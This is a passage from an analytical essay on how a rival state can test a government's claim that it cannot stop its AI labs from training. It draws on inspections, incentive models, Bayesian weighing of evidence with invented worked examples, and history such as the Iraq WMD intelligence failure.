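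Trade secrets are the most obvious innocent reason to refuse access, and a strong one if inspectors want to read code or copy models. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that computations leave no physical traces, so a visitor cannot tell what a chip has been used for by looking at it. Cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs could confirm that a lab had followed a rule without revealing anything else, but they still require too much computation for most AI work. Counting chips or slowing the links between them requires no access to code, however, so trade secrets are a much less believable reason for a government to refuse a chip count.

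Military secrecy is also a real concern, but the government's claim is about private labs, so a rival can leave military sites out of its first request. If the government replies that the army shares those labs' data centres, it has admitted that the labs are less private than it said.

Domestic law may require a government to get permission before foreigners enter private buildings. The United States faced this problem with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. In 1998 Congress passed a law that lets officials obtain a warrant if a company refuses entry. The same law lets the president turn inspectors away on national security grounds, so it shows that Washington can open private sites and also how it might avoid doing so. A sincere administration could propose a similar law for data centres and, in the meantime, ask the labs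 to admit inspectors voluntarily.

Contact with staff needs less equipment but more trust. An engineer who described a secret training run to a foreign inspector might face prosecution for espionage. American law protects employees who confidentially report a suspected crime to their own government, even if they reveal a trade secret, but it doesn't cover reports to a foreign one. The rival could therefore ask the government to name a neutral body and promise in writing not to punish anyone who speaks to that body. A government that refuses to make this promise loses some credibility, especially if it says it doesn't know what its labs are doing, because it is turning down an easy way to find out.

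Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. That presumption makes sense for countries that have already agreed to inspections. A government that has promised nothing is entitled to bargain, so a rival should draw a weaker conclusion from its refusal.

### The danger of rewarding weakness

Helping a government that cannot stop its labs can give it a reason to leave them running. Bapat (2011) studied this problem in *Transnational Terrorism, US Military Aid, and the Incentive to Misrepresent*, using a game-theoretic model of American military aid to countries where terrorists operate. A country loses the aid once the terrorists are gone, so it has little incentive to eliminate them. Economists call this moral hazard, where protection against a problem weakens the incentive to end it.

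The reasoning needs only a simple comparison. A government gains by leaving the problem alone if:

yearly aid × years it expects the aid to last > what it would gain by ending the problem

Suppose a halt would be worth 10 to a government that wants one, and its rival sends help worth 3 a year until training stops. If the government expects four years of help, it gains 12 by delaying and 10 by halting, so even a sincere government might hesitate. If the rival instead promises 3 a year for four years only if training has stopped, a halt is worth 22 and delay brings nothing.

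American experience fits the model only loosely. Political Violence at a Glance's *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket* (2015) compares Yemen, where American aid surged after the bombing of the USS *Cole* in 2000, with Indonesia, which received more help after the Bali bombing of 2002. By 2015, Indonesia had almost eliminated the threat of transnational terrorism from its territory, while al-Qaeda's local branch controlled most of southern Yemen. Yemen's rulers may have kept the threat alive to keep the aid, but Yemen was also a much weaker state and was sliding into civil war. *Paying Them to Hate US* (2020) provides statistical evidence that is broader but less direct. Across 173 countries from 1968 to 2014, it finds that more American military aid made a country more likely to produce anti-American terrorism. Resentment alone could explain this, without any government choosing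 to do less against terrorism.

Treating weak governments gently also encourages strong ones to appear weak. *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* (Bapat, De la Calle and colleagues, 2016) examines the common advice to punish states that sponsor terrorists but cooperate with states that merely host them. Because outsiders often cannot tell the two apart, the advice gives sponsors a reason to pose as hosts. Publicly promising help to governments that cannot stop their labs would likewise give governments that can stop them a reason to pretend they cannot.

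Penalties have a different drawback. In *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (2012), Padró i Miquel and Yared modelled a government, the "principal", that relies on a local "agent" to prevent disturbances such as riots, terrorism or tax evasion. The game repeats over time:

1. The agent decides how hard to work at preventing a disturbance. The principal cannot see this effort.
2. A disturbance either happens or does not. Effort makes it less likely but cannot rule it out.
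3. The principal can leave the agent in charge or intervene with force, and it chooses how much force to use. More force hurts them both more.
4. The principal cannot bind itself to keep intervening later, so the agent has to believe that it will still want to.

In this model, the best achievable arrangement includes repeated, damaging interventions. The principal intervenes even when the agent was probably trying, because an agent who never suffered for failure would stop trying. The principal also cannot commit to a punishment it will later regret, so it must trade off how harsh an intervention is against how long it lasts.

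A rival that cannot see how hard a government is working faces a similar choice. If it penalises the government whenever training continues, the government has a reason to try only if:

fall in the chance that training continues × penalty > cost of trying

Suppose a government loses 10 units by trying to halt its labs and 20 more as a penalty if training continues, and ignore anything it would gain from the halt itself. If it can stop its labs, trying cuts the chance that training continues from 100 per cent to 10 per cent. This reduces the average penalty by 18, so the government will try. If it is nearly powerless, trying cuts the chance only to 90 per cent and reduces the average penalty by 2, so the penalty does not make trying worthwhile. Only a penalty above 100 would change that, and the government would still suffer it nine times out of ten. Penalties for bad outcomes therefore work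 best on governments that are only pretending to be weak, and mostly just hurt those that really are.

The comparison with a principal and agent has limits, since a nuclear-armed rival cannot send troops into another country's data centres whenever an AI model appears. But the two theoretical models together suggest how to design offers. The rival should reward steps that it can see and the government can control, such as introducing a bill or admitting inspectors, and it should penalise missed steps, not continued training. Help should expire unless the government makes progress, but continue for some time after a halt, so that the government does not lose it by succeeding. It should also consist of things that only a government seeking a halt would want. Kydd and Walter's moderates lost trust for failing to stop attacks because nobody could see their efforts, and visible steps make the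 rival less likely to misjudge a government in the same way.

### The "unwilling or unable" test

International lawyers have an "unwilling or unable" test, whose name describes this problem almost exactly. Some governments hold that a country attacked by an armed group from another state's territory may use force there without that state's consent if the state is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. The United States relied on this reasoning when it began bombing the Islamic State in Syria in 2014.

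The American legal scholar Ashley Deeks (2012) complained that the test had little agreed content and proposed factors to fill it in. In that scheme, the victim state should:

- seek the host's consent or cooperation before acting alone
- consider the nature of the threat
- ask the host to deal with it, and allow a reasonable time for a response
- assess how much control and capacity the host has in the area
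- assess the measures that the host proposes to take
- take account of its past dealings with the host

Deeks allowed exceptions, such as when a request might lead the host to warn the group. Partly for that reason, the United States did not tell Pakistan in advance about the May 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden.

Critics object that the test has no clear basis in the UN Charter and that too few states have endorsed it to make it customary law. Several states, including Mexico and Brazil, have questioned such broad readings of self-defence. The victim state also judges its own case, and in practice only powerful countries can act on that judgment, usually on the territory of weaker ones. A state that accepts the test's logic may still find it hard to apply, because Deeks's factors cover what to examine but not how much incapacity is enough.

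The factors are a sensible checklist for judging a claim about AI labs, particularly the advice to ask first, allow time and examine the host's own plan. They provide no legal excuse for attacking a data centre, because the right of self-defence in the UN Charter depends on an armed attack, and training a model is not one. The test also gives little help in telling unwillingness from inability. Both have the same legal consequence, so a victim state does not have to decide between them, but a rival does when choosing between help and pressure.

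### Threatening trade instead

Goldstein and Salib prefer pressure, arguing that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to obtain a mutual deal on pacing AI, because China will not agree to remain permanently in second place. Their proposal concerns a China that does not want to slow down, but the same threat would also test a claim that it can't. A government feigning inability would have a new reason to use the power it said it lacked, as Pakistan did under pressure from the FATF, while one that really was powerless could only suffer the losses.

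If training continues after the threat, the rival still does not know whether the government is unable to stop it or values AI more than trade.

Trade pressure also works in both directions. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out that China controls roughly 70 per cent of the world's rare earth supply and restricted exports when Washington put pressure on it. Intel, Qualcomm and other American chipmakers have earned more in China than in the United States. Supply chains also rerouted around earlier tariffs, so throttling trade might lose much of its force before it changed anyone's policy. If Washington claimed that it could not halt its labs, Beijing could test the claim by threatening to restrict the same minerals, and the chipmakers' dependence on China would strengthen the threat.

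There is also disagreement about whether trade belongs in these talks. Thorbecke wants to keep them separate from the economic contest so that risks to human survival do not become bargaining chips. The Center for American Progress argues that a joint slowdown requires mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust, and Goldstein and Salib could reply that a trade threat adds to that interest. But an early threat could confirm Beijing's suspicion that safety is a pretext for containment, and would give a sincere Chinese government an innocent reason to refuse everything else. A rival would learn more by making its requests first and threatening trade penalties only if the government refuses versions that meet its stated objections. Even then, the rival should ask for a step that a weak government could take, such as admitting inspectors, so that a sincere government can avoid the penalty.

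## Combining the evidence and avoiding misjudgment

By the time a rival has studied a government's laws, court cases and data centres, and made a few requests of its own, it will probably have evidence pointing both ways. Probability theory offers a simple method of adding it up. The observer starts with the odds that the inability is genuine rather than feigned, then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence:

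final odds = starting odds × first ratio × second ratio × ...

A ratio above 1 makes genuine inability more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely.

### A worked case

Suppose that a rival starts at even odds and then watches an imaginary government for six months.

| What the rival sees | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the inability is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 1 to 1 |
| Leaders make speeches calling for a halt | 1.1 | 1.1 to 1 |
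| The legislature passes a halt law and funds a regulator | 2 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Prosecutors charge a lab that the government used to favour | 3 | 6.6 to 1 |
| The government admits foreign inspectors to data centres | 6 | 39.6 to 1 |
| Activity at the data centres does not change | 0.5 | 19.8 to 1 |

Odds of 19.8 to 1 mean a probability of 19.8 ÷ 20.8, or about 95 per cent.

The speeches hardly count, because a government can make them whether or not it is sincere. The ratio of 2 for the law is based on all sincere governments and half of feigners passing it. The ratio for the prosecution is based on only a third of feigners risking it. The ratio of 6 for inspectors comes from the earlier example of a rival that asks to install meters.

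Unchanged activity is harder to score because it fits both genuine and feigned inability. But a government that is really trying to halt its labs usually causes some disruption even when it fails, such as a delayed building permit or a postponed order for chips. If activity were unchanged in 40 per cent of genuine cases and 80 per cent of feigned ones, the ratio would be 0.5.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each piece of evidence adds something new. The law and the prosecution may not, since ministers could have planned both as one campaign to impress the rival. If every feigner willing to prosecute would also have passed the law, then a third of feigners would do both, and the two acts would have a combined ratio of 3 instead of 6. The final odds would fall to 9.9 to 1, or about 91 per cent, and the chance that the government is feigning would nearly double, from about 5 per cent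 to 9.

All these ratios are judgments. There is no long record of governments saying they could not stop their AI labs, so an analyst cannot count how many were lying. It therefore makes sense to vary the numbers one at a time and see how the answer changes.

| Change to the calculation | Final odds | Probability of genuine inability |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the law and prosecution counted together | 9.9 to 1 | 91% |
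| Leave out the speeches | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Leave out the law and the prosecution | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| Leave out the inspectors | 1.65 to 1 | 62% |
| Leave out the unchanged activity | 19.8 to 1 | 95% |
| Start at 1 to 4 instead of even odds | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |

The result depends most on the likelihood ratio for admitting inspectors. If it were 2 instead of 6, the probability would fall to 77 per cent. An analyst with limited time should therefore find out what the inspectors can do. If they visit only sites that the government has picked, after a month's notice, a government feigning inability would admit them almost as readily as a sincere one, so the ratio should be close to 1.

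The analyst should also score what did not happen. A government publicises the acts that help its case, so anyone who counts only those acts will tend to believe it. If a sincere government would probably have appealed a court defeat and this one let the deadline pass, the missed appeal should get a ratio below 1. The analyst can guard against a list that favours the government by writing down the questions before the evidence arrives.

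### From a belief to a decision

A probability of 91 per cent does not tell the rival what to do, because punishing a sincere government and trusting a feigner may do very different amounts of harm. Trusting is the better choice when its expected cost is lower:

chance of feigning × cost of trusting a feigner < chance of sincerity × cost of punishing a sincere government

Rearranged, this gives a threshold. The rival should trust the government only if

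odds of genuine inability > cost of trusting a feigner ÷ cost of punishing a sincere government

Suppose punishing a sincere government always does the rival 10 units of harm, while the harm from trusting one that is pretending grows as its labs approach a dangerous capability.

| Time until the dangerous capability | Cost of trusting a feigner | Odds needed for trust | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
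| Two years | 10 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One year | 30 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Three months | 120 | 12 to 1 | 92% |

Odds of 9.9 to 1 are comfortably enough to justify trust with a year to go but fall just short with three months to go, even though the government has done nothing to deserve less trust. An analyst who mistakenly counted the law and the prosecution separately would have reached 19.8 to 1 and recommended trust, so an error of only four percentage points would have reversed the decision.

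However, the threshold would not necessarily rise, because late pressure could also be more dangerous, for instance if it led to a war between nuclear powers. If both mistakes became four times as harmful, the odds needed would stay the same.

Debs and Monteiro (*Known Unknowns*, 2014) reach a similar result about preventive war. In their model, a state considers a secret military investment that would shift the balance of power. If its rival could observe the investment perfectly, the threat of attack would deter the state from investing, and peace would hold. If the investment might go undetected, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence. War becomes more likely as the rival's information gets worse, and as the feared shift in power grows relative to the losses from fighting. On their account, this explains why the United States attacked Iraq in 2003 and not North Korea, which had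 a real nuclear weapons programme but could have retaliated severely against America's allies.

Debs and Monteiro also link the invasion to the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the United States should treat an unlikely but disastrous threat as if it were certain. By the threshold, punishing a government that is 99 per cent likely to be sincere makes sense only if trusting a feigner would do more than 99 times as much harm as punishing a sincere government. Someone might believe that about advanced AI, but they would then have to accept that hardly any evidence could persuade them, so there is little point in asking the other government for more.

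The rival often doesn't have to choose between trusting the government and punishing it. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that is unsure whether a rising one has hostile aims. If the declining state adopts limited containment, the rising state has less to gain by pretending to cooperate, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. A rival could likewise strengthen its own defences and restrict the labs' access to chips while offering the government temporary help.

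Suppose that this middle course costs the rival 3 units if the government is sincere and 40 if it is feigning. With three months to go and odds of 9.9 to 1, the expected costs are:

- trust: 0.092 × 120 = 11.0
- punishment: 0.908 × 10 = 9.1
- the middle course: 0.908 × 3 + 0.092 × 40 = 6.4

With these numbers hedging is clearly the best choice, even though the choice between trust and punishment was close.

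### How leaders and agencies read signals

Real governments rarely weigh evidence this way. Yarhi-Milo studied how British leaders and intelligence agencies judged Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s, and how their American counterparts judged the Soviet Union's under Carter and in Reagan's second term. Drawing on interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents, she found that leaders relied on vivid information, above all their impressions of the other side's leaders, while agencies relied on counts of weapons, which they had the staff and expertise to track.

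Both habits led people astray. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler three times in 1938 and came away believing that he would keep his word. Hitler had promised not to take the rest of Czechoslovakia, but he took it the following March. American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake about Gorbachev. Reagan and his Secretary of State, George Shultz, had fundamentally changed their view of Soviet aims by mid-1988, partly because of meeting Gorbachev in person. The agencies did not make the same change in their formal estimates until mid-1989, and in one published five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

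The agencies' reasoning was also partly circular. They used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used the estimates as evidence of Soviet intentions. AI analysts could easily do the same. If they assume that a government is protecting its labs, they may classify an unexplained data centre as a secret training site, then cite the site as proof that the government is protecting them.

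In the worked case, an agency that counts chips would probably give most weight to the unchanged activity, while a president who had enjoyed a summit would probably give most weight to the speeches. If he gave a warm private assurance a ratio of 5, it would count for nearly as much as the inspectors. His officials might not correct him. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter, recalled having to allow that Carter might understand the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev better than the agency did, because Carter had met him. Analysts and leaders could record their ratios separately before a summit, which would at least show how much the meeting had changed those ratios.

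Prior beliefs matter as much as position. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, never accepted Gorbachev's concessions as evidence of good intentions. Cyrus Vance, Carter's first Secretary of State, did not see even the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as evidence of an expansionist plan. Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which observers were right about their adversaries. All of them served Western democracies, so her findings may not apply to officials in Beijing.

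Experiments also give reason to doubt that costly signals are convincing on their own. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) compared the people who send such signals with those who receive them. Much as the theory predicts, more resolved senders were more willing to pay an extra cost, but paying it did little to convince the receivers.

Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon got a more encouraging result in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), a survey experiment with 89 current and former members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, and with the Israeli public. Tying hands and sinking costs each made a threat look more resolute to both groups. But the politicians differed widely in how credible they found the signals, and the differences followed their general outlook on foreign policy, not their military or political experience. A panel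 of experienced officials could therefore all lean the same way, so a government that wants a balanced reading should consult both hawks and doves.

These two experiments concerned threats, whereas a government that says it cannot halt its labs is trying to reassure its rival, which seems to be harder. In *Quick on the Draw* (2022), a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, people took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not take the removal of even a large part as credible evidence of conciliation. *Price of Peace* (2020) found that reassuring signals worked best on the people who least needed reassurance, which left the public more divided.

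If officials react the same way, one new data centre could undo the effect of several closures. A sincere government should expect its rival to undervalue what it gives up, and the rival should check whether it would have given the same low ratio to a hostile act that required as much sacrifice. But survey respondents risk nothing by being wrong, and Quek has described the evidence on costly signals as mixed, so these findings are better used as warnings than to correct a particular number.

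### Iraq, 2002 to 2003

Before the American invasion of March 2003, Iraq said it no longer had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programmes. This was essentially true, but the United States and many other governments did not believe it. A government that truthfully says it cannot stop its AI labs would have the same difficulty proving a negative.

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and probably held up to 500 tons of chemical ones. The presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005) concluded that these assessments "were all wrong".

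The agencies had good reasons to be suspicious. Iraq had used chemical weapons, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found a nuclear programme far more advanced than any intelligence service had suspected. Iraq secretly destroyed much of what it had not declared that year, along with the evidence, according to passages Time quoted from a 2006 CIA review. This left it with few records to prove its case later. In the review, which the National Security Archive (2013) later published, the CIA concluded that most of what Iraq was saying by the end of 1995 was accurate. By then few people were prepared to listen, and Iraq's genuine but clumsy moves towards openness seemed only to confirm that it had been hiding things.

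The WMD Commission accepted that it was reasonable to start by suspecting Iraq, but criticized analysts for letting the suspicion harden into a presumption, so that they in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons and took contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. Iraq had bought aluminium tubes of exactly the size and material used in rockets it had declared in 1996. Most agencies thought the tubes were for enriching uranium and dismissed Iraq's explanation that they were for rockets as a cover story. If an analyst would have drawn the same conclusion whatever Iraq said, its explanation had a likelihood ratio of 1 and could not properly strengthen the case.

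The agencies also counted some evidence twice. Nearly everything they believed about Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission also found that repeated reports on one subject in the president's daily briefing could look like confirmation even when they all came from the same source. The worked case had the same flaw because it counted one political campaign twice, once as a law and once as a prosecution.

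Some officials did better. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to build a nuclear weapon, and both the bureau and the Energy Department questioned whether the tubes suited centrifuges. According to the National Security Archive, every dissent recorded in the October estimate turned out to be correct.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after a four-year gap. On March 7, 2003, twelve days before the war began, chief inspector Hans Blix gave the Security Council a mixed report, *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*. His teams could reach sites promptly, had found no evidence of banned work in mobile or underground facilities, and had overseen the destruction of 34 missiles that exceeded the permitted range. But Iraq had handed over few new documents, and only 10 of the 38 people the inspectors had asked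 to interview in private had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Blix said that Iraq had become more cooperative since late January, perhaps because of outside pressure, and that the remaining checks would take months. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, some council members wanted to give him more time, while others insisted that Iraq had made no strategic decision to comply.

An example with invented numbers shows how an observer might have read the evidence fairly. Suppose that in November 2002 the observer put the chance that Iraq had hidden weapons at 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, and that inspectors had an even chance of missing such weapons over three months. Finding none would cut the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82 per cent, and another three months with the same result would cut the chance to 69 per cent. The observer would still have believed that Iraq probably had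 weapons, but there would have been a strong argument for letting Blix continue, because each month without a find made that belief less secure.

Iraq's own behaviour made the truth harder to see. Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator after his capture that he had concealed the state of his weapons programmes largely out of fear of Iran. He also assumed that the CIA was good enough to discover that the weapons were gone, according to an account carried by CBS News. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how both admitting more about past weapons and continuing to deny them made other countries unlikely to lift sanctions. Saddam also had trouble getting subordinates to carry out his policy.

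A government that cannot control its labs might hide that fact because its leader does not want voters, or a third country, to see how weak the state has become. An observer who gets evasive answers should therefore consider who else will hear them before treating the evasion as a sign that the government is only pretending to be unable to stop its labs.

Better analysis might not have prevented the war, since an administration that has already decided to act will not change course when an analyst corrects a likelihood ratio. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides historians into those who think the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and terrorism, and those who think it mainly wanted to extend American dominance. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had shaped the intelligence. But in July 2002 the head of British foreign intelligence, just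 back from Washington, had reported that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy".

### When evidence goes out of date

Any estimate of a government's sincerity describes the people who were in charge when it acted. An election can replace them within weeks. Suppose that the rival is 91 per cent confident in the present leader, that the leader has an even chance of losing the next election, and that the rival would start again at 50 per cent with the successor. Its confidence in whoever will be governing after the election is then:

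0.5 × 91% + 0.5 × 50% ≈ 70%

That is below the 75 per cent the rival needed with a year to go. The rival could reasonably trust the government today and still refuse a bargain that depended on how the government behaved after the vote.

The constitution bars Trump from a third term, so the United States will have a new president by January 2029. If Trump promised to fund monitors at data centres for ten years, his successors would have to pay most of the cost and would face most of the temptation to stop paying. China has no presidential term limit, so a promise by Xi could last longer. But it would depend heavily on him, and few institutions could hold him to it if he changed his mind.

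Leaders change their minds, which is the type shift problem that Patell and Guest describe. Carter signed the SALT II treaty limiting nuclear forces in June 1979. Six months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration. A Soviet analyst who had relied on the signature would have been out of date by January, even though Carter was still president.

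A leader's speeches and private assurances are weak evidence once he has left office. A law remains in force after he leaves, though a successor may neglect it, and if inspectors already in place are made to leave, their departure warns the rival. A government's ability to halt its labs usually changes more slowly than its willingness, because a new president inherits the same courts and statutes. When a government changes, the rival should therefore keep most of its conclusions about the state's powers and reconsider those about the leader's aims.

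Governments can also contradict themselves without any change of leader, because their agencies disagree. A justice ministry might prosecute a lab in the same month that the defence ministry gives it a contract. The prosecution may be for show, with the government feigning inability, but it may equally reflect a real dispute that the leader has not settled. Braut-Hegghammer found such disagreements inside the Iraqi state over what to disclose and what to deny, but foreign analysts saw only a regime that kept changing its story.

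In a real quarrel between agencies, the losing agency usually complains, officials resign or leak documents, and the leader eventually has to choose, whereas in a staged one neither agency gets in the other's way. Until the rival can tell which it is seeing, it should give most weight to the agency that could actually stop the training, and count a prosecution as worth much less than 3 if the defence ministry is openly undermining it.

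Splits can also lead to a change of government. In August 1991 the head of the KGB, the Soviet defence minister and other hardliners detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power, but failed within three days. If they had succeeded, the West's six years of evidence about Gorbachev's intentions would have been of very little use in judging the people who then controlled the Soviet army.
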